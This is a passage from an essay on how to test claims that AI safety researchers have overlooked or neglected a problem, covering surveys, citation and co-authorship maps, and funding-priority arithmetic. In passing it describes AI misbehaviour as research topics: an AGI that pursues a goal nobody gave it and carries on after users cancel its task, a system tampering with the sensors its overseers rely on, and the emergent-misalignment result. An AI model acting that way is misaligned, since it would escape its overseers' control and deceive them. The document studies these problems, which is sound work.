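In a sample of 59, the size of the February survey, a problem that 5 percent of researchers have noticed has a 95 percent chance of coming up if all of them would mention it. If only half of them would, the chance falls to 78 percent. For a problem that 1 percent have noticed and would mention, the chance is 45 percent, and for a problem that nobody has noticed it is zero at any sample size. A survey in which nobody mentions a problem is therefore good evidence that the problem isn't widely recognised, but poor evidence that nobody has thought of it.

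The simplest way to make surveys more useful is to ask open questions before showing any list of dangers, and to stop respondents from going back to change their answers. Once they have read a description of an AGI inventing its own goals, nobody can tell whether they would have thought of it themselves. Showing half of the sample the description before the open questions would reveal how much it affects their answers.

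Another change is to ask outsiders too. For the running example, these could be roboticists, philosophers who study how people choose their ends, psychologists who study motivation, and critics of the field. The results should be reported separately for each group, because the interesting answers are dangers that outsiders mention and insiders don't. Most of those will be familiar problems under other names, so somebody has to search for each one before calling it a blind spot. The searching takes time, but each answer also supplies new search terms.

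The last change is to ask for predictions instead of worries. Before publishing an experiment, researchers describe the set-up to experts and ask what they think happened. A confident prediction that turns out to be wrong can reveal a blind spot that the expert couldn't have listed.

In the best-known case, from 2025, researchers trained a language model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this result emergent misalignment. Other researchers who followed up on the finding have written that a survey of experts before publication showed it to be highly unexpected. If so, experts misunderstood how training on a narrow task affects the rest of a model's behaviour, and a survey of their worries might never have revealed that misunderstanding.

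But this is evidence that researchers had a wrong expectation, not that they overlooked a problem. A researcher might have considered the possibility years earlier and decided it was unlikely. The strength of the evidence also depends on how the survey worked. If experts see the result before rating how surprising it is, many will overstate their surprise to be polite or understate it because the result seems obvious in hindsight, so it is better to have them commit to a prediction first. The survey should also include some experiments that came out as most people would expect, and perhaps some invented results, because authors are most likely to run such a survey when they already believe they have found something startling. If 30 experts all get one experiment wrong, that isn't 30 separate pieces of evidence, since they have probably read the same papers and made the same assumption.

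### A questionnaire for self-generated goals

The following questionnaire puts these ideas together for the running example. Respondents answer the first two questions before they see the rest.

1. Which danger from advanced AI do you think researchers have most overlooked? Describe how it would happen.
2. Suppose an AGI does serious harm by pursuing a goal that nobody intended it to have. Describe up to three ways in which it could have come to have that goal.

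The next page contains a description: *While it is running, an AGI thinks about what it wants. It decides to pursue something for its own sake that no designer, user or other AI system gave it, and it carries on even if its users cancel the task it was working on.*

3. Before today, had you come across this idea? (No; a passing mention; a detailed description; I have described it myself.) If so, where and when?
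4. Suppose that companies build AGI. How likely is it that at least one such system does this within ten years? If one does, how likely is it to cause a catastrophe?
5. Suppose that 600 people work full time on technical AI safety. How many of them do you think work on this problem now? If the total had to stay at 600, how many should?
6. How many weeks did you spend on this problem in the past year? Did you publish anything about it?
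7. Researchers plan to have a language-model agent ask itself, in 1,000 separate runs, why it follows its users' requests. In how many runs will it end up pursuing a goal that nobody gave it? Give your best guess and a range that you are 90 percent sure contains the answer.
8. What is your discipline, and whose writing on AI risk do you read most?

Two people should independently sort the answers to the open questions, using the three conditions for self-generated goals. Suppose 80 respondents are asked how an AGI could acquire an unintended goal, and 12 describe an AGI that reaches one by reasoning. That would count against a broad framing claim that researchers leave this step out of their thinking. The version in the template is about surveys and textbooks, so testing it would still require checking those texts. If nobody describes the step but half the sample later say they had come across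 it, then those researchers know the idea but don't readily think of it.

Researchers' answers about where they saw the idea are only leads, and somebody still has to open each work and check that the idea is there. The answers can't refute the claim that earlier work missed the idea, because they came after it.

For the shortage claim, the fixed total of 600 avoids the ambiguity in the February survey, because putting more people on this problem means putting fewer on others. Respondents' guesses about how many people work on it now may be badly wrong, which would also be useful to know. If the median guess is 30 but the reported weeks suggest the true number is nearer three, researchers may be leaving the problem alone because each assumes someone else is working on it.

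## Mapping who cites whom

A citation map might reveal a literature that no alignment researcher reads, which a survey of those researchers would miss. Authors list the work they used, or at least knew about, so a map of who cites whom can show whether another group of researchers studies a problem and whether anyone in alignment cites them. On such a map, the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's that Swanson connected would have formed two groups with no citations between them. For self-generated goals, the groups to look for include the robotics, planning and multi-agent researchers whose terms appeared in the earlier table.

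### Three ways to link two papers

Most citation maps use one of three measures, which *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) defines:

- Direct citation links two papers when one cites the other.
- Co-citation links two papers when a third paper cites both.
- Bibliographic coupling links two papers when both cite the same source.

Coupling and co-citation are old ideas. The references in *Return to basics* (2020) include Kessler's 1963 article on coupling and Small's 1973 article on co-citation.

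Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019), in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, give a formula for each measure. If c(i,j) is 1 when paper i cites paper j and 0 when it doesn't, the strength of the link between i and j is:

```
direct citation        = the larger of c(i,j) and c(j,i)
co-citation            = Σ c(k,i) × c(k,j), summed over every paper k
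bibliographic coupling = Σ c(i,k) × c(j,k), summed over every paper k
```

Direct citation between papers i and j is always 0 or 1. Co-citation is the number of papers that cite both, and coupling is the number of references they share.

Take six invented papers, three on alignment and three on robots that set their own goals.

| Paper | Subject | Year | Which of the six it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
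| A1 | Alignment | 2015 | None |
| A2 | Alignment | 2019 | A1 |
| A3 | Alignment | 2024 | A1, A2, R2 |
| R1 | Robotics | 2014 | None |
| R2 | Robotics | 2018 | R1 |
| R3 | Robotics | 2023 | R1, R2 |

The three measures produce different links, each with a strength of 1.

| Measure | Within alignment | Within robotics | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | A1–A2, A1–A3, A2–A3 | R1–R2, R1–R3, R2–R3 | A3–R2 |
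| Co-citation | A1–A2 | R1–R2 | A1–R2, A2–R2 |
| Bibliographic coupling | A2–A3 | R2–R3 | A3–R3 |

All four links between the subjects come from a single citation, A3's reference to R2. Co-citation turns it into two links, which makes the subjects look closer than they are. Coupling links A3 and R3, which don't cite each other but both build on R2, so R3 is a good paper to suggest to A3's author.

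Some fields have much longer reference lists than others, which would make all their links look strong. To correct for this, Waltman and colleagues divide each link by the total strength of the paper's links:

```
normalised link from i to j = strength(i,j) / sum of i's links to all papers
```

By coupling, A3 has one link to A2 and one to R3, so each link gets a value of 1/2. A2 is linked only to A3, so the link from A2 to A3 gets a value of 1.

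Researchers disagree about which measure groups papers best. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, judged groupings by how well they kept together the references of articles that cite at least 100 works, and found direct citation the most accurate. The 2019 study, which Boyack also worked on, judged groupings by the similarity of titles and abstracts. It found coupling more accurate than direct citation, and co-citation the least accurate. One reason co-citation ranked last is that it can't link a paper that nobody has cited yet. Among economics papers, 31 percent had no co-citation links, compared with 4 percent that had no coupling links.

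According to *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018), direct citation works well on large collections, but bibliographic coupling might be better for small or medium ones. Someone checking a blind-spot claim will probably have a few hundred papers, so coupling is a sensible way to group them. Direct citation is still the best measure of whether one group reads another, because it shows which group cites which.

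### Drawing the map

The map starts from seed papers, perhaps five to ten from each literature that might be relevant. For the running example, one set would cover alignment work on reflective stability and goal misgeneralization, and others goal autonomy, goal reasoning and autotelic agents. It helps if someone from each field chooses its seeds, because an outsider tends to pick the papers that outsiders already know.

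The searcher then follows the seeds' references back to older work and their citations forward to newer work. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two free databases, supply both for most papers. Two or three rounds can produce thousands of papers, so the searcher needs a rule for which to keep. For example, in a variant of direct citation, Waltman and colleagues added an outside paper only if it had citation links to at least two of the papers they were grouping, since a paper with one link does not help to connect them.

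A program then sorts the papers into groups. In the method that Waltman and colleagues use, each pair of papers in the same group gets a score equal to the strength of their link minus a threshold, and the program looks for the grouping with the highest total. With direct citation and a threshold of 0.5, splitting the six papers by subject scores higher than putting them all in one group. The split keeps six links and has six pairs, for a score of 6 − 6 × 0.5 = 3. The single group keeps seven links but has 15 pairs, for a score of 7 − 15 × 0.5 = −0.5.

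With a threshold of 0.1, though, the split scores 5.4 and the single group 5.5, so the same citations now produce one group instead of two. Someone who reports that alignment and robotics form "separate groups" should therefore run the program at several thresholds and check that it still separates them.

The names given to the groups can also leave out topics. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) maps citations at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Its map has a group on fairness, a group of similar size on explaining models, and a large catch-all group for social science, ethics and accountability. A problem that only six people study could easily end up in a catch-all group whose name doesn't mention it.

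Next, the searcher counts the citations from one group to another and compares the count with what chance would give. A simple estimate is:

```
expected citations from X to Y =
    citations that X makes × share of all citations that Y receives
```

In the example, the alignment papers make four of the map's seven citations, and the robotics papers receive four. By chance, we would expect 4 × 4/7, or about 2.3, citations from alignment to robotics, and there is one. From robotics to alignment, we would expect 3 × 3/7, or about 1.3, and there are none. Seven citations are too few for these differences to mean anything. But if 400 alignment papers made 2,000 citations within a map, and a robotics group received 10 percent of all the citations in it, we would expect 200 from alignment to robotics by chance, and finding only six would be striking.

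The estimate doesn't account for dates, and a 2015 paper can't cite one from 2018. A better test is to have a program reshuffle the citations a thousand times, keeping each paper's date and the number of citations it makes and receives. Even then, nearly every pair of groups will cite each other less often than they would by chance, because researchers mostly cite their own field. Comparing the robotics group with other neighbours of alignment, such as economics or decision theory, is more informative. If alignment papers cite those at a third of the chance rate and robotics at a thirtieth, alignment researchers are neglecting robotics in particular.

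Direction matters here as well. If roboticists cite alignment papers, they read alignment research, but this doesn't show that alignment researchers read theirs.

Last, the searcher reads the papers that link the groups, such as A3. Authors who know both literatures are the most likely to have combined them, so one of these papers may refute an absence claim.

### Three possible results

If the map contains no group that works on the problem, that gives the absence claim some support, but only about as much as an empty search would, because the searcher may have chosen the wrong seeds. The relevant papers may also be scattered across groups. *Whose fairness?* (July 2026) grouped 692 papers on bias in AI by the similarity of their abstracts and compared the groups with categories assigned by hand. Papers on language models mostly fell into two neighbouring groups. Papers on fairness in graphs,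 which are networks of connected data, were spread over all four groups, with no majority in any of them. Someone looking for a separate group on that topic would not have found one, even though the papers exist. Papers on self-generated goals could be spread across robotics, planning and philosophy in the same way.

Second, alignment papers may cite a group about as often as they cite other neighbours. In that case, it would be wrong to say that alignment researchers have never come across the work. A framing claim could still be true, because an alignment paper might cite work on curious robots for its training method and ignore the part about choosing goals. The searcher therefore needs to read the passages around the citations.

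The most interesting result is a group of researchers who work on the problem but whom alignment papers rarely cite. Someone first has to check the group's papers against the definition, because they may all study related problems rather than self-generated goals. If the papers fit, the absence claim may still be true, since it covers only people who write on alignment, but it is less impressive because other people have worked on the problem for years. The claimant would do better to say which literature alignment researchers should read and what they would learn from it.

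### Who writes with whom

The best-known map of a divide near alignment uses co-authorship instead of citations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined whether AI safety researchers also work with people in AI ethics, which covers harms such as bias and unaccountable decisions. They argue that citations are a noisy sign of influence, whereas writing a paper together shows real engagement. But their map can't show who reads whom, because two groups could study each other's papers closely and never collaborate.

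They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, four on machine learning, five on language processing and three on ethics or security. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords caught 91 percent of safety papers and the ethics keywords caught 80 percent of ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 and 56 percent. They therefore used a language model to check each remaining paper's main topic, which left 6,442 papers.

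Papers with only safety keywords were labeled safety (2,874), those with only ethics keywords were labeled ethics (2,959), and the other 609 were labeled mixed. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers. The network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51 percent of them were mixed.

Overall, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers.

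The "Baseline" of 83.1 percent in the table of results is the figure before any authors are removed, not the figure expected by chance. Roytburg and Miller report that it is significantly higher (p well below 0.01) than in networks where they shuffled the labels or rewired the links, but they don't give the chance value. We can estimate it from the other percentages, which imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each one across the divide. Safety researchers therefore fill about 55 percent of the places in these collaborations. If camps made no difference, two collaborators would belong to the same camp about 51 percent of the time (0.55² + 0.45²).

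Even 51 percent is probably too low a baseline. A joint paper counts toward both of its authors' labels, which makes those labels more likely to match. Suppose two authors have three papers each, one of them joint, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If each author's label follows the majority of their papers, the two labels will match 62.5 percent of the time. Roytburg and Miller shuffled authors' labels, which removes this effect from the baseline. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating the authors' labels would be fairer. The divide would probably remain, but it would look smaller than a gap between 83 and 51 percent.

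Someone who has written only safety papers can't have co-written a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because the joint paper would have to be both. Every collaboration across the divide therefore involves at least one mixed author. The calculation must have put the mixed authors, who are half of the total, in one camp or the other, and a different rule for sorting them could change the result considerably.

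### Removing the connecting authors

Roytburg and Miller also removed the authors with the most collaborators, to see how much the two camps depended on them.

| Authors removed | Collaborations within a camp |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% |
| 100 | 85.8% |
| 200 | 89.7% |
| 400 | 90.7% |

They then traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of these chains. The paper's abstract describes this group as 5 percent of *papers*, but the results are about authors.

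Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a few people. Their comparison with chance doesn't support this very well. With shuffled labels, the top 5 percent were still on 86.4 percent of the chains, so almost all of the concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors. Removing 200 authors lowered the share to 50.8 percent in the real network and 47.5 percent in the shuffled one. In the network with rewired links, it fell much further, from 77.0 to 18.3 percent.

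The distances between people also show a smaller divide than the headline suggests. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were assigned at random. But they connected only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from safety than from their own field.

### What the labels and conferences decide

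This map's results depend largely on the keyword lists. "Testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, so a paper on gender bias that mentions validation may count as mixed. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, although researchers in both fields use both words.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of them also in *Mind the Gap!*, and compared the labels with those in that study. The ethics labels agreed closely. Silva's safety class was narrower because it left out general work on robustness and explainability, and Silva concludes that the scope of "safety" is a matter of definition. Explainability is one of the subjects the two fields share, so leaving it out of *Mind the Gap!* would probably make them look further apart.

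The choice of conferences has a similar effect. *Mind the Gap!* drew 1,349 of its 6,442 papers, about a fifth, from two ethics conferences. People who publish mainly at those two will mostly have co-authors who do the same, so dropping the two conferences might well lower the 83.1 percent.

For the running example, the bigger problem is that the conferences leave out relevant work. Silva found 2,182 safety papers, of which 37 were on agent foundations, the area that includes reflective stability, and 14 on scheming and deception. Silva takes such small numbers as a sign that the field's peer-reviewed output contains almost no research on catastrophic risk. That may be true, but much of this research appears in preprints, company reports and forum posts, which neither study included. *Mind the Gap!* also covers no conference devoted to robotics or multi-agent systems, and uses no keywords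 for agents that set their own goals. It can therefore show a gap between safety and ethics, but not one between alignment and a literature it didn't include.

### Maps built from words

A map can also group papers by the words they use. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh drew one in *AI Safety for Everyone* from the 383 papers in their review. To be included, a paper had to be mainly about AI, give the need for safe AI as part of its motivation, and offer something useful beyond one narrow application. They then linked terms that appeared in the same title or abstract, and the terms formed four clusters:

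- people and society, with terms about trust, accountability and health (the largest cluster);
- safe reinforcement learning, on controlling agents that learn by trial and error;
- supervised learning, mostly on classifiers that cope with noisy data;
- attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety continues a long tradition of making technology safe, and that this breadth challenges the idea that the field is mainly about existential risk. The papers do show that many people concerned with safety work on ordinary failures of current systems. But the proportions result from the search, which used the term "robust" as well as "safe" and largely missed preprints and forum posts. Under Silva's definition, most of the supervised-learning cluster would not count as safety research.

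The map is also a poor place to look for a rare problem, because it shows only terms that occur in at least ten papers. A term for self-generated goals that occurred in nine papers would be left out. None of the four clusters is about the goals of AI systems, even though the review includes work on mesa-optimization.

In 2026 the same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, published a larger map, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, this time including preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. They measured similarity with a model that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and sorted the papers by risk and by remedy. Both fields worked on explaining models, on flawed benchmarks and on learning human values. Mesa-optimization and self-improving agents came up mostly in safety papers,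 and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision came up mostly in ethics papers.

A map based on wording groups papers by topic, and a citation map shows who reads whom. The most promising places to look for an unread literature are where the two maps differ. If a set of robotics papers resembles alignment papers in wording, but neither group cites the other, researchers in the two fields may be working on the same problem without knowing it. Papers that cite each other but use different words help with the vocabulary problem by supplying new search terms.

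The two kinds of map are therefore better kept separate. However, the Map of Science, a public tool from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), combines citations and text similarity to sort research from around the world into nearly 92,000 clusters. The distances on the map are also only approximate, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Two neighbouring clusters may have similar abstracts but few citations between them. The tool is still a quick way to find candidate literatures, but it sizes clusters by their papers from the last five years, so the 1990s work on goal autonomy may look tiny.

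### Links that a map misses

An author can cite a work without engaging with it. For their 2026 map of safety and ethics research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify how almost every paper treated the other field, based on its full text. Sixty percent of safety papers never referred to ethics research, and 75 percent of ethics papers never referred to safety research. Of the papers that did refer to the other field, about 85 percent did so only superficially, but a citation map would still show links for many of them.

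These judgements are uncertain. The two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, and at first their agreement with the model was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figure isn't an independent check. For a blind-spot claim, there are often few enough citations between two groups for a person to read them all.

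Forum posts and system cards cause the opposite error. They mostly refer to other work through links in the text, which citation databases rarely count. If a LessWrong post spends ten paragraphs on a robotics paper, the map won't show the connection. The searcher can collect the links from relevant posts and add them to the map as citations, though this is tedious.

New papers are also hard to place, since few people have had time to cite them. Bibliographic coupling works from the day a paper comes out, because it depends on the paper's own references. Counting citations between groups year by year also shows recent changes that a single total would hide. For example, two citations a year until 2023 and 30 in 2025 would suggest that alignment researchers have recently found the other literature.

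Finally, ideas can spread without citations. A researcher may pick up an idea from a talk, a textbook or a colleague who used to work in robotics, and people often stop citing an idea's source once everyone in the field knows it. If alignment researchers never cite a group but use its distinctive terms, some of them have probably come across its ideas. Emailing a few of them, with two or three of the group's main papers attached, would be an easy way to find out.

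## Telling a neglected problem from a hard one

If searches, maps and surveys all suggest that hardly anyone works on a problem, the next step is to find out why. Perhaps nobody has thought of it, or perhaps a dozen people each spent a few months on it, got nowhere and moved on. There would be almost no papers in either case, but only in the first has the field overlooked the problem. In the second, extra effort might well be wasted.

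### What each cause leaves behind

The table lists seven reasons for a small literature and the evidence that would point to each.

| Cause | Past attempts and abandoned agendas | Stated reasons | Open-problem lists and funding calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the problem | None | None, and specialists who read a description say it is new to them | Absent from all of them |
| Researchers think it unlikely | Some discussion, few projects | Arguments that it won't happen, often in a comment or a footnote | Absent, or listed with a low probability |
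| They think it too hard | Several that ended without results | An account of where people got stuck | Listed as open, but funders get few good proposals |
| They think it premature | Few, some of them paused | A condition for starting, such as more capable models | Listed as future work |
| It seems too obvious to write about | None on the problem itself | Papers on other topics take it for granted | Absent |
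| People study it privately | None in public | Hints in system cards, talks or job adverts | Companies hire for it, but outside funders don't mention it |
| It brings no money or publications | Projects that ended when a grant did, rejected papers | Researchers say they would work on it if someone paid them | On researchers' lists but not on funders' |

A problem that nobody has noticed is easy to confuse with one that seems too obvious to mention, because neither has its own literature. Asking five specialists is a quick way to tell them apart. If they all describe the problem immediately and in similar terms, it is common knowledge. If they have to think about it, or disagree about what would happen, somebody should probably write it up.

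When researchers call a problem premature, it is worth checking whether their reason still holds. Google DeepMind's safety team set goal drift aside because models reasoned too weakly to cause it, but one sign of weakness the team cited has since disappeared. The decision may still be right, but the team needs new reasons for it.

People's accounts of why they stopped can also mislead. A researcher who ran out of money may prefer to say that the problem was premature, so an explanation given when the work stopped is more reliable than one given five years later. The Shallow Review's list of inactive agendas is a good place to find people to ask.

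A problem can also become neglected because it is hard. Suppose the first few people who try to solve it fail. Funders lose interest, nobody teaches it, and ten years later newcomers haven't heard of it. A survey of those newcomers would suggest that nobody had noticed the problem, even though earlier researchers had worked on it.

### The three-factor formula

Funders and career advisers often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a version for people who want to do good with their careers, although it calls the first two factors scale and solvability. Drawing on that guide and on *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises it, we can write the formula as:

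```
importance    = good done / % of the problem solved
tractability  = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done / extra person
```

In practice, tractability is the share of a problem that doubling the effort on it would solve. 80,000 Hours suggests that doubling the effort might remove 10 to 100 percent of the damage from an easy problem, but only about 1 percent from one where progress is slow. Neglectedness is one divided by the number of people already working on the problem, since one extra person is a larger proportional increase for a team of six than for a team of 100.

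Here are two problems with invented numbers.

| | Self-generated goals | Misgeneralized goals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe that a full solution would remove | 1 percentage point | 2 percentage points |
| Share that doubling the effort would solve | 1% | 10% |
| People working on it now | 6 | 100 |

One percentage point is 10,000 in a million, so one extra person would reduce the risk by:

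```
self-generated goals:  10,000 × 0.01 / 6   = 17 in a million
misgeneralized goals:  20,000 × 0.10 / 100 = 20 in a million
```

The results are nearly equal, even though one problem has 17 times as many people on it. But suppose doubling the effort on self-generated goals would solve 10 percent of the problem instead of 1 percent. An extra person there would then reduce the risk by 167 in a million, about eight times as much as on misgeneralized goals. If it would solve only 0.1 percent, the reduction would be 1.7 in a million, a twelfth as much as on misgeneralized goals. People who claim that a problem like self-generated goals needs more people usually offer a head count, which is the easiest of the three factors to estimate, but the claim also depends heavily on tractability, which is the hardest.

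Every line of the formula must also refer to the same problem, and 80,000 Hours warns that the result will be wrong if importance and neglectedness don't. The mistake is easy to make in a shortage claim because the broad problem sounds most urgent and the narrow one has the fewest people working on it. If someone took the risk from all misaligned AI, say 10 percentage points, and divided by the six people who study self-generated goals, the answer would be 167 in a million, ten times too high.

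Neglect is also hard to judge because people may help with a problem while working on something else. Few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, for example, but much biomedical research helps explain them. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and rates the problem as less tractable to account for indirect effort, since doubling a small direct effort adds little to a large indirect one. For self-generated goals, the indirect effort would include research on keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable.

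80,000 Hours also assumes that people spend at least $1 million a year on any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, because somebody is usually working on even obscure problems. This is a sensible default after only a quick search.

### Why an untried problem looks like a hard one

*Against neglectedness* argues that this framework gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours itself says that neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for it. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health but gets little direct research, partly because many scientists believe it is very hard to solve. A newcomer who took the small number of researchers as a reason to work on ageing, without asking why there were so few, would miss this evidence that the problem may be hard.

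It is just as easy to mistake a neglected problem for a hard one. If nobody has tried a problem, it has no record of progress, so someone who judges tractability by past progress will rate it as hopeless. Intractable problems, in turn, look neglected because researchers give up on them or avoid them. In both cases, an outsider sees a few people working on the problem and no results.

A neglected problem differs from a hard one in how many serious attempts it has had. Suppose an attempt makes visible progress half the time on a tractable problem and one time in 20 on a hard one. Suppose also that we start with even odds that the problem is hard.

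| Record | Chance of this record if tractable | Chance of this record if hard | Chance that the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| One attempt, failed | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| Five attempts, all failed | 3% | 77% | 96% |
| One attempt, succeeded | 50% | 5% | 9% |

If no one has tried to solve a problem, the lack of progress is no evidence of how hard it is. Five failed attempts are strong evidence of difficulty if they were independent, but if they all used the same method, they may show only that the method doesn't work. Old failures are weaker evidence if new tools have appeared since.

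People seldom publish failed attempts, so a problem in the third row can look like one in the first, even after a literature search. Grantmakers and organisers of research fellowships can help more, because they know which of the projects they supported produced nothing. Someone making the claim could ask three or four of them whether anyone has proposed work on the problem and what came of it.

The last row is a good reason to try solving the problem. One success would reduce the chance that it is hard from 50 percent to 9 percent, and no amount of argument about whether it is neglected is likely to reduce that chance as much. 80,000 Hours similarly sees value in exploring new problems, because one that nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think.

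### What 53 experts said about 105 research areas

When a problem has no track record, people usually rely on expert opinion instead. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked researchers to rate technical work on making AI reliable and secure.

They divided the work into 105 areas and invited 515 people, mostly authors of papers that they had picked as examples of each area. Fifty-three rated at least one area. That is 10.3 percent, although the report prints 10.6. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew about and then rated the areas within them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

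- Importance: solving the area's main challenges and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's underlying challenges.

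O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the areas by it.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities in models | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 | 6 |
| Debate between AI systems | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 | 39 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 | 44 |

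Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when its human supervisors can't check. Access control means limiting who and what can reach a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to prevent theft. Both are rated high on importance and much lower on tractability, but the low tractability ratings probably have different causes. Researchers working on ELK lack a method they trust. Access control involves fairly well-understood security engineering across a whole company, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it needs a longer and more expensive programme. A low tractability rating can therefore mean either that nobody knows how to solve the problem or that solving it would take more than $10 million.

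The fixed sum also mixes tractability with neglectedness. An extra $10 million over two years adds five times the usual budget to an area that gets $1 million a year, but only 5 percent to one that gets $100 million a year. Two areas could therefore get very different ratings here even if they were equally tractable in 80,000 Hours' sense, meaning that doubling the effort would solve the same share of each problem.

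With so few raters, small differences mean little. If one of the four people who rated access control had given it two more points for tractability, it would have matched ELK. The top-ranked area, on how new capabilities emerge as models grow, got a perfect 5 for importance from three people. Averages can also hide disagreement. The 12 tractability ratings for "building verifiable and robust AI architectures" averaged a middling 3.33, but their variance was 2.97, the highest for tractability among the ten areas the report lists for significant disagreement. Most of these people must have rated it either very tractable or hardly tractable at all.

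O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability. These included every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as whole-brain emulation and ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. An area with few specialists is likely to get few raters, so the survey may leave out the areas that most need checking for neglect. But a dropped area isn't necessarily neglected. Thousands of papers deal with fairness in AI, but few of their authors answered this survey.

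The list of the 15 "most promising" areas contains a mistake. To qualify, an area was supposed to average at least 4.0 on both questions, but the areas in 11th and 12th place scored 3.86 and 3.5 for tractability. The areas ranked 16th and 19th in the full results meet the cutoff but aren't on the list. The list appears to be the 15 areas with the highest product of the two average scores. The area in 12th place, on how language models reason, is also in the report's separate table of important areas that are hard to make progress on.

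Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues treat as a strong signal to funders. But most respondents were rating their own specialities, and researchers who thought their speciality was unimportant or hopeless would probably have left it. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this raised the scores.

Eight specialists rated ELK and on average considered it important, so it would be wrong to claim that the field had overlooked it. The ratings can't show whether ELK gets too little work, because the survey didn't cover how many people work on each area. They also can't show that ELK is inherently hard, only that these specialists were lukewarm about what $10 million could buy in early 2025.

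The survey provides even less evidence about a problem that isn't on its list. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that O'Brien and colleagues had left out, so the list was clearly incomplete. None of the 105 areas is about self-generated goals. The nearest are "embedded agency" (agents that reason about themselves as part of the world), which ranked 59th, and "lifelong learning and goal-directedness in LLM agents", which ranked 46th.

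### Do researchers choose the easy problems?

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* gives another reason an important problem might get little work. He argues that researchers choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not those problems matter most. He calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there.

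The argument assumes that some problems are bottlenecks that someone must solve for humanity to survive, and that most alignment research doesn't address them. The post doesn't defend this assumption but links to earlier posts that do.

In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader compared this view to that of the language researchers who insisted for years that neural networks only imitated understanding. Much of the work they dismissed as superficial turned out to be real progress. Wentworth accepted that progress can be indirect. His test is whether work will still be useful once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and AI systems have changed unpredictably. He thinks most work based on current training methods fails this test. He and the reader agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might pass. Wentworth thought it could plausibly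 handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

His main premise is that progress is much easier to measure than its value. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he carries on and funders continue to pay him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, even if nobody decided that they were the important ones.

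One commenter disputed the example, arguing that the theoretical objections to ELK and debate are far from a proof that neither can work, and that researchers too often give up on an approach at the first obstacle. If he is right, Alice left too early, and Bob may be working on something that matters. The IAPS ratings fit Wentworth's example only weakly. ELK scored slightly higher than debate for importance (4.25 against 4.10) and slightly lower for tractability (3.25 against 3.50). With eight and ten raters, these differences could easily be due to chance.

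Wentworth thinks a similar selection happens inside AI companies. A chief executive who wants to build AGI first will meet several safety researchers and adopt the views of the one whose theory best allows for a race. The executive may be completely sincere and still choose the theory because it is convenient.

This kind of selection affects people who have tried a hard problem, but Wentworth adds that many never get as far as trying one. His third character, Carol, is studying ELK when she realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that nobody would see anything wrong. She wonders for a few seconds how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to an easier version. Wentworth thinks she lacks the technical background to see how to begin, and he proposes recruiting people with the skills of a physicist with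 a doctorate.

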